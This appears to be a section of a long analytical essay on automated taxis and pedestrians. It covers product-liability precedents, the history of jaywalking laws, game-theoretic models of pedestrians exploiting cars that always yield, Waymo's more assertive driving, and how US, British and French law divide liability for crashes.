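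The Supreme Court of California explained why strangers need this protection in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969). Sandra Elmore's Rambler had covered only 2,751 miles when it began throwing up sparks, swerved across the road and hit Anna Waters's car. The evidence suggested that the drive shaft had come loose because of a defect. The court ruled that Waters could sue the manufacturer and the dealer without proving carelessness, although she had never bought or used a Rambler.

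The judges wrote that bystanders, if anything, deserve more protection than customers. A buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, "whereas the bystander ordinarily has no such opportunities". This applies even more strongly to automated taxis. Waters could have recognised a Rambler, but a pedestrian cannot tell which software version an approaching taxi is running or how that version responds to people crossing away from a junction.

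But *Elmore* concerned a broken part and a driver who had done nothing wrong, and the court spoke of bystanders injured "without any fault of their own". It shows that a stranger can sue over a defect, but not that failing to prepare for jaywalkers is one. *Larsen* and *Passwaters* are more useful on that question because they required designers to plan for crashes regardless of who caused them.

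By 1977 carmakers' earlier defence, that collisions are not what cars are for, had few supporters. That year, in *Huff v. White Motor Corp*, the Seventh Circuit abandoned its own rule from *Evans*, calling it "a distinct minority" position. Courts and legislatures have since changed much else in product liability, but they have not restored that defence.

### Obvious dangers and foreseeable misuse

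The rule about obvious dangers gives the comparison better support. Even in *Larsen*, the Eighth Circuit remarked that "knives cut, axes split, dynamite explodes", and that a maker need not warn users of dangers they already know. Under the Restatement's similar test, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer, with ordinary knowledge, would expect, and everybody knows that a car can kill somebody who walks in front of it.

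This rule makes sense for a cook, who can see the blade and keep clear of it, but much less when one person can see the danger and another is hurt by it. In the Seventh Circuit's *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), Philip Schemel was in a car travelling lawfully at 55 miles an hour when a Chevrolet Impala hit it from behind at about 115. He sued General Motors for selling a car that could go so fast. The majority, relying on *Evans*, said that the dangers of excessive speed are "neither latent nor concealed", and that a manufacturer need not guard against "grossly careless misuse" by reckless drivers.

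The danger was obvious to the Impala's driver. But Schemel's car was in front, and the Impala would have closed the last 100 metres in under four seconds. Knowing that some people drive at 115 miles per hour would not have helped Schemel. Kiley, dissenting again, doubted that even defensive driving could have saved Schemel's car. According to his opinion, Schemel had argued that a car's capacity for such speeds, unlike knives and guns, has no beneficial use. General Motors answered that drivers need reserve power for overtaking.

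The court later overruled *Schemel* to the extent that it relied on *Evans*. Even so, carmakers still sell cars that can go far above any American speed limit, which is what Schemel complained about.

The danger from an ADS is also partly hidden, and in that respect it is more like the fuel oil in the whiskey than the sharpness of a knife. Anyone crossing North Mill Avenue in 2018 could see that a car was coming, but they could not tell by looking at it that its software did not treat pedestrians as intending to cross unless they were near a crosswalk.

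Publicizing such a danger would make it more obvious but would not reduce it. Taken literally, the rule about obvious dangers would reward a manufacturer for removing the guard from a fan, since bare blades are easier to notice. A taxi company could likewise announce that its cars are not designed to anticipate jaywalkers. Adults who heard the announcement might take more care, but it would not protect a three-year-old.

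American courts have also become less willing to excuse a maker when someone deliberately misuses its product. *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.*, decided by the Supreme Court of Georgia in 2022, concerned a feature that let people put their current speed on a photo or video. Christal McGee was using it at 107 miles an hour when she hit the back of Wentworth Maynard's car. The company had warned users not to "Snap and drive", and the lower courts dismissed the claim against it.

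Georgia's highest court reversed them. It held that a manufacturer must use reasonable care when choosing between designs, to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks. This duty has no blanket exception for deliberate misuse or for injuries to somebody other than the user. The Maynards alleged that the company knew drivers were competing to reach 100 miles an hour and that it could change the software through updates. Because the case was at an early stage, the court assumed these allegations were true and did not decide whether the company was liable.

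The Supreme Court of Georgia contrasted this with *Modisette v. Apple*, a 2018 case in which a California court found that Apple had no duty to stop drivers using its phones at the wheel. The California judges stressed that nothing Apple did had induced the reckless driving. An operator of automated taxis likewise does not encourage anyone to jaywalk. But its position is harder to defend than either technology company's, because its own vehicle hits the pedestrian, whereas Apple's phone did not hit anyone. The operator also has recordings of how people behave on that street and can change the software before the next trip.

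### What can be said for the comparison

Ordinary cars depend on strangers too, as the comparison's defenders point out, since a pedestrian who runs into the road increases the risk from any vehicle. An ADS should therefore be able to rely on others wherever a careful driver with the same information could.

But matching ordinary cars may be too modest an aim. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) warns that this aim may lead developers to overlook new kinds of failure and may waste the chance to build vehicles that are "considerably safer". That chance matters because strangers never agreed to the existing level of risk from cars either. The death rate on today's roads is a useful benchmark, but it is not acceptable just because people put up with it.

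Automated vehicles can also benefit strangers, whereas a knife does nothing to protect the person standing next to the cook, so the taxi compares better than the table might suggest. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) collects public comments from San Francisco, including one from a cyclist whom drivers had hit twice and who welcomed the driverless cars because "they are always paying attention". People who volunteer comments are not a representative sample, but Waymo's figures show 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which suggests that this cyclist may well be right.

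*The positive risk profile of self-driving cars*, a post on the blog Driverless Future, develops this into an argument against delay. A coffee machine or an electric drill can hurt somebody but rarely prevents an injury, while a self-driving car can prevent crashes as well as cause them. Keeping it off the road may therefore lead to injuries that it would have prevented.

The invented taxi fleet from earlier shows how this trade-off works. Human drivers seriously injured 100 people, the taxis injured 80, and a software change that slowed the taxis beside parked vans would have reduced that to 50. Suppose these are annual figures. If a regulator keeps the taxis off the road for a year until the company makes the change, 20 more people are injured that year. Afterwards the change prevents 30 injuries a year, so the delay has paid for itself after

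20 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.67 years

or about eight months. This holds only if the company would otherwise have left the change out. If it would have made the change within the year anyway, the delay injures 20 people for nothing, although more of those spared by the delay would have been pedestrians.

Total injuries are lowest if the regulator lets the taxis run and sets a firm deadline for the change. The argument against delay is therefore a good reason to be careful about when and how to enforce a stricter standard. It gives little reason to reject the standard itself, because requiring a cheap improvement once the taxis are running does not keep anybody in a more dangerous car.

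Driverless Future also argues that companies can ground defective self-driving cars wirelessly and almost instantly, whereas recalls of coffee machines take a long time and rarely reach every owner. The federal query into whether Waymo had fixed its cars' behaviour around school buses suggests that correcting a fault can take longer than grounding a fleet. Still, the blog is right that companies keep control of their cars, and this counts against the comparison with knives. An operator can change how all its taxis approach a row of parked vans, while a knife-maker can do almost nothing about a knife it sold last year, so the operator has far less excuse for leaving a known danger in place.

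Of the two comparisons, mainly the one with ordinary cars holds, and only if it includes the driver. Like a car with a good driver, an automated taxi can be safe even though it will sometimes hit a person who steps out too late for any careful driver to stop. But a good driver would slow down for boys playing on the pavement, whether or not they were likely to obey the law, and the taxi has to do the same.

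## Whether other road users should adapt, and whether they do

A careful driver slows down for boys playing on the pavement, and their parents should teach them to stay out of the road. So Andrew Ng's idea that people should adapt to a new kind of vehicle was not odd. The dispute is over how much a company can fairly ask people to adapt, and whether they would adapt as it hopes.

### Railways and streets

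Ng's main precedent was the railway, where people learned not to stand on the track. That lesson is easy to learn because the rails show exactly where it is dangerous to stand, fences line much of the route, and few people need to be on the track except at a level crossing. By contrast, people live, shop and get out of their cars on streets, and they have to cross them.

A train can also do very little to protect somebody in its way. It cannot swerve, and steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. A train travelling at 30 miles an hour that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs

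13.4² ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 90 metres

to stop, whereas a car braking hard from the same speed needs about 13. It makes sense to put most of the burden on the person near the track, who can avoid the collision far more easily than the train can. An automated car can steer, brakes as well as any other car and reacts faster than a human driver, so the same reasoning puts more of the burden on the car.

In *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017), Rodney Brooks pointed out that most countries still hadn't fully automated their public transport, even though teams of specialists run trains on fixed tracks. The nearest railway equivalent of a robotaxi would be a driverless streetcar sharing the road with cars and pedestrians, and Brooks wrote that nobody was proposing even to test one. He expected driverless ride services to start in areas where people reliably obeyed "walk"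 signals.

Robotaxis have since spread well beyond such areas. That counts against Brooks's forecast, but it also weakens Ng's case, because the cars needed less help from the public than he had suggested.

### How crossing the street became an offence

Americans have been through a much larger campaign to make pedestrians adapt. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how city people in the early twentieth century regarded the street as open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others, and children played in it. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cars in cities was 10 miles an hour, and judges usually took the pedestrian's side. As late as 1921, an Illinois judge struck down a city's rule requiring people to cross at right angles or on crosswalks.

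Traffic probably killed more than 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, and about three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians. Many people wanted to change the car itself. In 1923, 42,000 Cincinnati residents, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Local motor businesses paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by a wide margin. According to Norton, the threat of this law did more than anything else to convince the motor industry that it had to make pedestrians responsible for their own safety.

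The word "jaywalker" helped. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was somebody too backward to know how to walk in a city. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit shouted it through a megaphone at careless pedestrians. In 1921, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking.

The industry also tried to shape accident statistics. In 1924 the carmakers' trade association began sending newspapers blank accident forms. Reporters filled them in and returned them so that the association could tell the papers what caused accidents. George Graham, who ran the scheme, had announced before the first forms came back that pedestrians were at fault in most cases. By that November Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame 70 to 90 per cent of accidents on jaywalking. He suspected "a smoke screen" to hide the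 industry's own shortcomings.

Cities across the country copied a Los Angeles traffic ordinance that took effect in January 1925 and included fines for jaywalking. A traffic commission dominated by motoring interests had hired a doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft it. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it taught people the new rules through nightly radio talks. Police then blew whistles at offenders so that bystanders would laugh at them.

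The industry helped make crossing the street an offence, with allies among the police and safety reformers. But the campaign seems to have changed whom people blamed more than how they walked. Norton found that even in Los Angeles, most people went on crossing wherever they thought it was safe.

In 2018 Streetsblog's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame “Jaywalkers”* used this history against Ng, accusing the industry of wanting to turn pedestrians into robots for the convenience of robot cars. That is unfair to Ng, who was asking people to be courteous around a few vans in Texas. But he also wanted the industry to work with government to change how people behave, and the companies that would benefit from a new standard of behaviour are badly placed to decide what it should be.

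### Legal again in New York

Lawmakers have recently begun to undo these rules. Under section 21955 of the California Vehicle Code, it is still an offence to cross between two neighbouring junctions with signals outside a crosswalk, but police may no longer stop anyone for it unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision.

The main argument for this change was unequal enforcement. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2147 analysis* (2022) quotes supporters who found that police in three cities cited Black people for jaywalking about five times as often as white people, relative to population. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2021, pointing out in his veto message that 63% of the crashes that killed pedestrians over five years resulted from pedestrians acting against traffic controls or safety laws.

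That figure is the best evidence in the record for asking people to adapt, since it suggests that fuller compliance would save many lives. However, it depends on someone's judgement of what caused each crash, and pedestrians who died could not give their account. The figure also doesn't show that fines make people comply.

New York City went further with the City Council's *Local Law No. 98* (2024), which lets people cross any road except a limited-access highway, at any point and against the signal. They must take due care and yield to traffic that has the right of way, but failing to yield is not a violation. CBS News' *Jaywalking officially legalized in New York City* reports that jaywalking had been illegal there since 1958 and that the change would take effect in February 2025.

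The council's review, *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior*, counted only 867 jaywalking summonses in 2024, 93% of them to Black or Hispanic people. It found no clear evidence that similar changes in Denver and Virginia Beach had caused pedestrian crashes to rise. However, the council was defending its own law. All three cities had also rarely enforced the old rules, so repeal may not have changed people's behavior much.

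These changes alter what a safety claim covers if it depends on lawful behaviour. Suppose a company had promised in January 2025 that its cars were safe in New York as long as pedestrians obeyed the law. By March, the same promise would have covered people crossing anywhere, against any signal, although neither the cars nor the pedestrians had changed. A company could also make such a promise easier to keep by lobbying for stricter rules for pedestrians, without preventing any injuries.

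### Shared responsibility under Vision Zero

Sweden's parliament took a different approach in 1997 when it adopted Vision Zero, a policy with the long-term aim that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Mobileye's researchers used the same name for their 2019 paper. Under the Swedish policy, road users have a duty to obey the rules. But if they fail to because they don't know the rules, don't accept them or can't follow them, then road authorities, vehicle makers, transport companies and others who design and run the system must take further steps to prevent serious harm. Many other countries follow a similar approach called the Safe System.

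On this view, Ng was entitled to make his request, but if people had refused, he would again have been responsible for the problem. The view also answers Brooks's argument that if people would change when asked, nobody would need the robots. A request that only partly works can still be worth making, as long as somebody has a duty to deal with what it leaves unsolved.

An operator of automated taxis is one of the system's designers. If its records show that people keep stepping out beside the same row of parked vans, it should slow its taxis there or reroute them, even if jaywalking is illegal. A city can remove parking spaces that hide people waiting to cross, or put a crossing where people already cross. It can also lower the speed limit to 30 kilometres an hour (19 mph), a speed at which pedestrians usually survive being hit. After the crash in Tempe, the city counted dozens of people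 on foot along the stretch of road where Elaine Herzberg had been crossing, away from any crosswalk. Unlike a change to Uber's software, a crossing there would also have protected people from human drivers.

When designers share responsibility, each can wait for another to act. An operator can change its software in months, while a city may take years to rebuild a junction, so the operator should not make its own precautions depend on the city's.

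Some changes to streets mainly serve cars. In the 1920s the automobile club in Los Angeles proposed public borrowing to build pedestrian tunnels near schools. The tunnels protected children, but the club's representative also valued them because they "expedited vehicular movement". An article in The Conversation warns that separating automated vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists throughout a city would be enormously expensive and make the city less pleasant. It adds that cities could already separate people from ordinary cars, which would remove much of the need for automated ones.

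### A game of chicken

Ng hoped people would become more careful, but they might become less careful. Norton writes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that before cars won priority, motorists in crowded towns who were unwilling to run people down faced "a virtual standstill". Automated cars could have the same problem because they are designed to avoid hitting people.

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed the problem as a game of chicken, in which two players head for a collision and each hopes that the other will give way. A pedestrian gains by stepping out in front of a car if

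(1 − p) × C < B

where p is the chance that the car yields, C is the cost of being hit and B is the value of the time saved. As p gets closer to 1, the left side shrinks towards zero and stepping out pays, however small the benefit.

Suppose that crossing now saves 20 seconds, worth 10 cents to the pedestrian, and that being hit would cost the equivalent of $1 million. If one human driver in 10,000 would fail to yield, the expected cost of stepping out is

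(1 − 0.9999) × $1,000,000 = $100

or a thousand times the benefit. If an automated car would fail only once in 100 million times, the expected cost falls to one cent, and the pedestrian should step out. The break-even point is one failure in 10 million.

Judging by these numbers, a sensible adult would step in front of a car to save 20 seconds only if the car were extraordinarily reliable. But people act on the chance they perceive, and nobody can tell one failure in a million from one in 100 million by watching traffic. Someone who has seen robotaxis stop every time may conclude that they always do. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* explains that once a person treats the chance of a crash as zero, how bad a crash would be no longer affects their decision.

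The model also leaves out braking distance. No car, however cautious its software, can yield to somebody who steps out too close for it to stop. Pedestrians who leave enough room will delay the passengers but probably won't get hurt. Those more at risk are pedestrians who get used to cars stopping and then misjudge the distance or step in front of a human driver who is looking at a phone. The article in The Conversation describes simulations suggesting that differences between automated and human-driven cars could increase crashes while both share the road.

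Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* sets out three futures that Millard-Ball considered. Pedestrians might take over city centres, leaving cars to drop people at the edge. Authorities might respond with fences, tickets and rules that make pedestrians liable for collisions. Or passengers might tire of the delays and go back to driving themselves, because a human driver can still make pedestrians give way. So far, California and New York have relaxed their rules for pedestrians, and demand for robotaxis has kept growing.

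The first of these may not be a bad result. Millard-Ball thought automated vehicles might help cities move towards neighbourhoods built around walking. His earlier post, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), also imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. The Los Angeles code of 1925 let pedestrians stop traffic at crossings without signals by raising a hand, but few did, because they didn't believe drivers would stop. They might expect a robotaxi to stop. Brad Templeton replies in *The dance between pedestrians and robocars* that most pedestrians will also be passengers at other times, and won't want roads where anyone can bring traffic to a halt.

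All this assumes that people can recognise an automated car. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball expected people to be cautious at first because they would not be sure which cars were automated. But today's robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors, and the bright orange paint Ng planned for his vans would also have shown pranksters which vehicles were sure to stop. Brooks had heard from a manufacturer that its engineers made their automated test cars look like its ordinary models because they feared other drivers would bully them.

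### What people do around automated cars

Surveys give some support to the model. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2022 Australian questionnaire in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers, and thought doing so was less risky. But people don't always do what they say they would, and most of these respondents had presumably never encountered an automated vehicle.

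In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) asked 27 volunteers to cross the path of a real autonomous vehicle 20 times each. When a volunteer and the vehicle were on course to collide, the vehicle randomly either kept its speed or halved it, with odds that changed as the volunteer got closer. The volunteers knew that it might try to go first. For safety, the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres a second, less than half a mile an hour, and a person on board could cut the power at any moment. The volunteers had to take small steps to match its speed.

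Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. Soni and Fox found that people's decisions about when to give way best fit a model in which a collision was only as bad as losing three seconds. In Millard-Ball's formula, someone who minded a collision that little would step out to save one second if the car had more than a two-thirds chance of yielding. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers were mostly avoiding an uncomfortably close pass rather than an injury, which seems right at that speed.

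The person on board had to make three emergency stops, and the volunteers involved said they had been deliberately testing that person and would not have been so aggressive without the safeguard. This is a minor result but the most revealing one. At least these few people took more risks because they trusted somebody to stop the vehicle.

Exploitation may also depend on culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people generally cooperate less with artificial agents than with other people when they know which they are dealing with, but that the tendency to exploit the agents varies by country. An operator therefore cannot assume that pedestrians in a new city will treat its cars the way pedestrians in the last city did.

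Some people exploit robotaxis by stepping in and out of their path as a prank, and protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024 two men there stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number, while the car waited for them to move. A human driver might have reversed or edged forward, so a car that always yields can make its passenger less safe, even if nobody touches the car.

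Other drivers take advantage too. Riders interviewed in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that human drivers readily cut in front of robotaxis because the robotaxis would not compete for a lane. One said a robotaxi kept letting others go and did not move for more than 30 minutes. Riders also linked this yielding to frequent hard braking.

Such incidents can't show how common the behaviour is, or whether pedestrians as a whole take more risks. Finding out would require comparing how people cross in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars on the same streets. But Waymo's low rate of pedestrian-injury crashes puts a rough limit on the harm, because it already includes the effects of any bad habits people had picked up by June 2026. Pedestrians would have to step out dangerously more than ten times as often as they did then, with the cars responding no better, before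 Waymo's rate matched that of average drivers.

### Cars that push back

If people exploit cars that always yield, a company can make its cars yield less. Soni and Fox built their vehicle on this principle, and argue that it needs to pose only a very small risk of collision, or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close, to make people give way some of the time. The article in The Conversation considers programming cars to hit people occasionally, and says it is hard to see how that could be legally or morally acceptable. Coming close is a milder threat, but it works only on people who notice it and can judge it. A small child might do neither, and the car would have less room to stop.

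*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes punishing bad behaviour instead. It tests this in an online game where a human driver and an automated car meet at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. The human can force a cautious car to back off even when the car has priority, so the proposed software adjusts to what that person did in earlier rounds. Each participant played 20 rounds against the same car, but on a real street a robotaxi may never meet the same driver again, so punishing that driver would do little to change their behaviour and would delay everyone behind them. Templeton suggests that passengers could save video of people who force their car to stop, and that the authorities could use facial recognition to find repeat offenders. That might deter pranks, but it would put everyone who crosses a street under surveillance.

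Waymo has made more ordinary changes. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, as saying the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The cars used to wait whenever another driver reached a stop sign at the same time. Now they are more likely to go, and they will cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck.

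One regular passenger, who had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car, told Bindley that she was now happy to take a Waymo downtown. But police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo in September 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them, and Bindley describes another that changed lanes without signalling. People also reported cars rolling through stop signs, though Waymo says it designs them to stop fully. Ludwick said that the cars are meant to respect the rules, but that rules sometimes conflict. A conflict between rules explains crossing the double yellow line, where the alternative is to block the road, but not the U-turn or the missing signal.

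The change has not visibly harmed Waymo's overall safety record. When Bindley wrote, the company reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 100 million miles. By June 2026 the figure was 95%, and the cars had driven most of their total miles since the earlier count. These totals combine several cities and many versions of the software, so they can't show the effect of the new style alone. A small rise in minor crashes or frightened pedestrians would not appear in them.

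A car can be inconsiderate by being timid as well as pushy. Brooks predicted "very wimpy" cars that would slow down and anger everybody. He gave the example of a day when snow blocks the pavements and people walk in the road. A car that refuses to pass them holds up everyone behind it. Even yielding to a pedestrian can be unhelpful. Templeton describes waiting at the roadside for a car to go by so that he can cross in the gap behind it. The driver sees him, brakes and waves him across in front, and by the time they have agreed who goes first, the gap has gone.

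It matters who a misjudgement would harm. If a Waymo takes its turn at a four-way stop and the other driver goes too, the likely result is a dent at low speed. But Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco pedestrian, told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front, while he was still in the crosswalk. He was unhurt and had only been "taken off guard". If he had turned back for a dropped phone, he would have stepped into the path of an accelerating car. Waiting until he reached the kerb would have delayed the Waymo's passenger by a few seconds.

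## Who pays: dividing liability between operators and third parties

If an automated taxi hits a pedestrian who has turned back for a dropped phone, the pedestrian bears the cost of the injury unless the law makes somebody else pay. That cost can include months of lost wages and years of nursing care.

Liability is usually meant to compensate the injured, give everyone involved a reason to take care, and settle claims cheaply. If a driverless taxi runs a red light and hits a pedestrian who did nothing wrong, a single payment from the operator serves all three aims. The aims conflict when the pedestrian or another driver is at fault. Paying an injured jaywalker in full covers their nursing care but removes one reason not to jaywalk. Reducing the payment to reflect the jaywalker's fault restores that reason, but it may leave a disabled person without enough money, and it adds the expense of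 lawyers arguing over the percentage.

Liability also influences some people and companies much more than others. Abraham and Rabin (2018), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, point out that when a careless driver injures somebody, the driver's insurer pays and the main cost to the driver is an eventual rise in premiums. They call the resulting incentive "very attenuated". Liability probably has more influence on a company with thousands of taxis, because the company has enough crashes for an insurer to set its premiums based on its own record.

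### One crash under several rules

Suppose a man crosses a street at night, away from any crosswalk. A speeding driver swerves round him and forces an automated taxi towards him. The taxi brakes half a second later than it should and hits him. His injuries cost 1,000,000 in the local currency. The court puts 40% of the fault on him, 50% on the speeding driver and 10% on the taxi's operator. The speeding driver has no insurance and no money.

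| Rule | Operator pays | Injured man bears |
|---|---|---|
| Any fault by the victim bars recovery | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Each party pays only its own share | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| The operator also covers the missing driver's share | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| The victim's ordinary fault does not count | 1,000,000 | 0 |

A few American states, including Virginia and North Carolina, still bar victims who were even slightly at fault from recovering damages. They soften this rule with the doctrine of last clear chance, under which the man could still recover if the taxi had the last real opportunity to avoid the crash. The operator could therefore owe nothing or the full 1,000,000, depending on whether a jury decides that half a second gave the taxi that opportunity.

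Most states use comparative fault instead, but they disagree about what happens when one of the parties can't pay. In Arizona, each party generally owes only its own share, so the operator would pay 100,000. California splits the damages by type. Under section 1431.2 of its Civil Code, each party at fault can owe the whole of the victim's economic losses, such as wages and medical bills, but only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain. If 600,000 of the man's losses are economic and 400,000 are not, the operator owes

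(60% × 600,000) + (10% × 400,000) = 400,000

The 60% is what remains of the economic losses after the court deducts the man's own share. In Texas, the operator would pay 100,000, but the man would get nothing if the jury put his fault at 51% instead of 40%. Waymo runs its cars in all three states, so the same software making the same mistake could cost it very different amounts.

Another rule divides the missing driver's share between the other two in proportion to their fault. The man was four times as much at fault as the operator, so he would bear 400,000 of the missing 500,000 and the operator 100,000, which brings the operator's total to 200,000. This avoids making a company that was 10% at fault pay for most of the harm, but it leaves the injured man to bear most of the speeding driver's share.

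The victim may have another source of money. Abraham and Rabin note that in most states, car insurers must include or at least offer cover against uninsured drivers. This cover pays what the victim could have recovered from such a driver in court. But people who don't own a car are less likely to have it, and they probably walk more.

The liability rule also affects how many of these crashes happen. Suppose a fleet has five a year, and a software change that makes its taxis more cautious would prevent four. The change would cost the operator 2,000,000 a year in slower trips and prevent 4,000,000 of harm, so it is worth making. But an operator that considered only its liability bill would make the change only if it cut that bill by more than 2,000,000. The change would save it nothing if the victim's fault bars recovery, and 400,000 if it owes only its own share. It would save 2,400,000 if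 it also had to cover the missing driver's share, and 4,000,000 if it had to pay for all the harm.

Reputation and regulation give companies other reasons to improve their software. Still, the example shows that a party's share of the fault can poorly reflect how much of the harm it could have prevented. Making the speeding driver pay does little good if he has no money, and making the injured man bear part of the loss doesn't make the taxi brake sooner.

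### How judges arrive at the percentages

The worked example takes the percentages as given, but judges often disagree about them. In the UK Supreme Court case *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015), a 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on a Scottish country road as the light was fading one January afternoon. She stepped out from behind the bus and ran. A car coming the other way hit her at about 50 mph, severely injuring her.

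The driver had seen the bus from at least 200 metres away and had not slowed down. In evidence, he treated the risk of children running out as irrelevant because it was "not his fault". The trial judge held that he should have anticipated a child crossing, "however foolishly", and slowed to between 30 and 40 mph. If he had, the girl would have got past before he reached her. But the judge called her conduct "reckless folly" and put 90% of the responsibility on her. A Scottish appeal court reduced this to 70%, and the Supreme Court to 50%. If her losses were £1 million, the three rulings would have given her £100,000, £300,000 and £500,000 on the same facts.

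Lord Reed explained why no court can prove that such a figure is right. The driver had broken a duty he owed to the girl, whereas she had failed to look after herself, so a court weighing one against the other "is not comparing like with like". Two of the five judges agreed with his account of the law but would have left her share at 70%. The crash was in January 2004 and the judgment in February 2015. Few claims take that long, but arguing about percentages can take a good deal of time and money.

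The cases that Lord Reed discussed still give some guidance:

| Case | What happened | Pedestrian's share |
|---|---|---|
| *McCluskey v Wallace* | A driver failed to notice a ten-year-old whom he could easily have avoided | 20% |
| *Baker v Willoughby* | Driver and pedestrian had a clear view of each other, and neither reacted | 25% |
| *Eagle v Chambers* | A driver impaired by alcohol hit a woman walking in the road | 40% |
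| *Ehrari v Curry* | A pedestrian stepped straight into the path of a vehicle going at a reasonable speed | 70% |

British judges tend to put more responsibility on the driver because a car can do far more damage to a person than a person can do to a car. That reasoning applies equally to an automated taxi. Comparing fault is harder, because the taxi has no driver whose attention can lapse, and any fault usually lies in decisions that engineers and managers made months earlier. A court would have to weigh a child's few seconds of carelessness against a choice about how fast a whole fleet should pass school buses. The company could foresee the child's mistake when it made that choice, which seems a good reason to give it the larger share of the liability.

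### Britain: the insurer pays first

In Britain, Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable if an insured vehicle causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless or that the software had a defect, but the award is still reduced if the victim was partly at fault. After paying, the insurer can claim the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as another driver or the company that wrote the software.

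In the worked example, the taxi's insurer would probably owe the man 600,000 and could then seek that money from the speeding driver. It would recover nothing, but unlike the injured man, it can spread that loss over many customers. If the software was at fault, the insurer is also much better able than he is to pay experts and argue with the manufacturer for years.

The Act leaves two difficulties for people who break the rules. First, it does not define when a vehicle "causes" an accident, except that partial causes count. If somebody steps out one metre ahead of a taxi moving at a sensible speed, the insurer can argue that the taxi did not cause the accident. Second, the Act reduces the payment according to the victim's share of responsibility, and to calculate the reduction a court must treat the vehicle's behaviour as the insurer's fault. The judge therefore has to assign the vehicle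 some share of the blame even if it did everything right.

Another complaint is that the Act treats victims unequally. If two people step out on the same street in the same way, one in front of an automated car and the other in front of a human driver, only the second has to prove negligence. But that difference may be small in practice. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* describes how courts across the common law world have stretched negligence in motoring cases, and quotes an Australian law reform body's 1984 finding that the requirement to prove fault had "lost a great deal of [its] original meaning" in such cases. Judges who find fault in a driver's momentary lapse might be slower to find it in software they cannot examine, so the Act may mainly keep victims of automated cars from doing worse than other victims.

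### France: a pedestrian's ordinary fault does not count

French law goes much further, and it applies to every motor vehicle. The *Loi du 5 juillet 1985*, known as the Badinter law, covers any traffic accident in which a motor vehicle is "involved". Injured people who were not driving receive compensation for their injuries whatever their own fault, unless that fault was both inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. The driver or keeper also cannot reduce the claim by blaming someone else.

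The man in the worked example would therefore receive the full 1,000,000. His fault was not the sole cause, and the speeding driver's part in the crash is no defence against him. The court would not need to find the operator 10% at fault, because the taxi's involvement is enough. The law can work without a human driver because it also applies to a vehicle's keeper, which for a robotaxi would presumably be the operator. Everyone riding in the taxi also counts as a non-driver and would have the same protection.

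Inexcusable fault is a narrow exception. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (1996), defined it as a deliberate fault of exceptional gravity that exposes a person, for no valid reason, to a danger they should have recognised. In that case, two pedestrians had crossed a four-lane main road in the rain, ignoring a marked crossing nearby, and suddenly appeared in front of a car that could not avoid them. The court overturned a ruling against the pedestrians. According to teaching material from UNJF, a French online law school, courts read the exception strictly because the law is meant to protect victims.

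Children under 16, people over 70 and people with a severe disability receive compensation even if their fault was inexcusable, unless they deliberately sought the injury. The law protects roughly the same people whom Austrian law forbids drivers to rely on.

The Badinter law also reduces the cost and delay of claims. The insurer must make an offer within eight months of the accident, or the victim's compensation earns interest at twice the legal rate. The insurer has less to investigate before making the offer because it doesn't have to argue about a pedestrian's share of the fault. Fault still affects compensation for property damage and for drivers' injuries. If the man's laptop broke in the crash, his carelessness would reduce what he received for it, and the speeding driver's fault would reduce or remove any compensation for the driver's own injuries.

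### The European Union's new product rules

The Badinter law makes whoever drives or keeps the vehicle pay. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers manufacturers' liability for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A robotaxi company that writes its own driving system can therefore be liable as a manufacturer even if it never sells the system.

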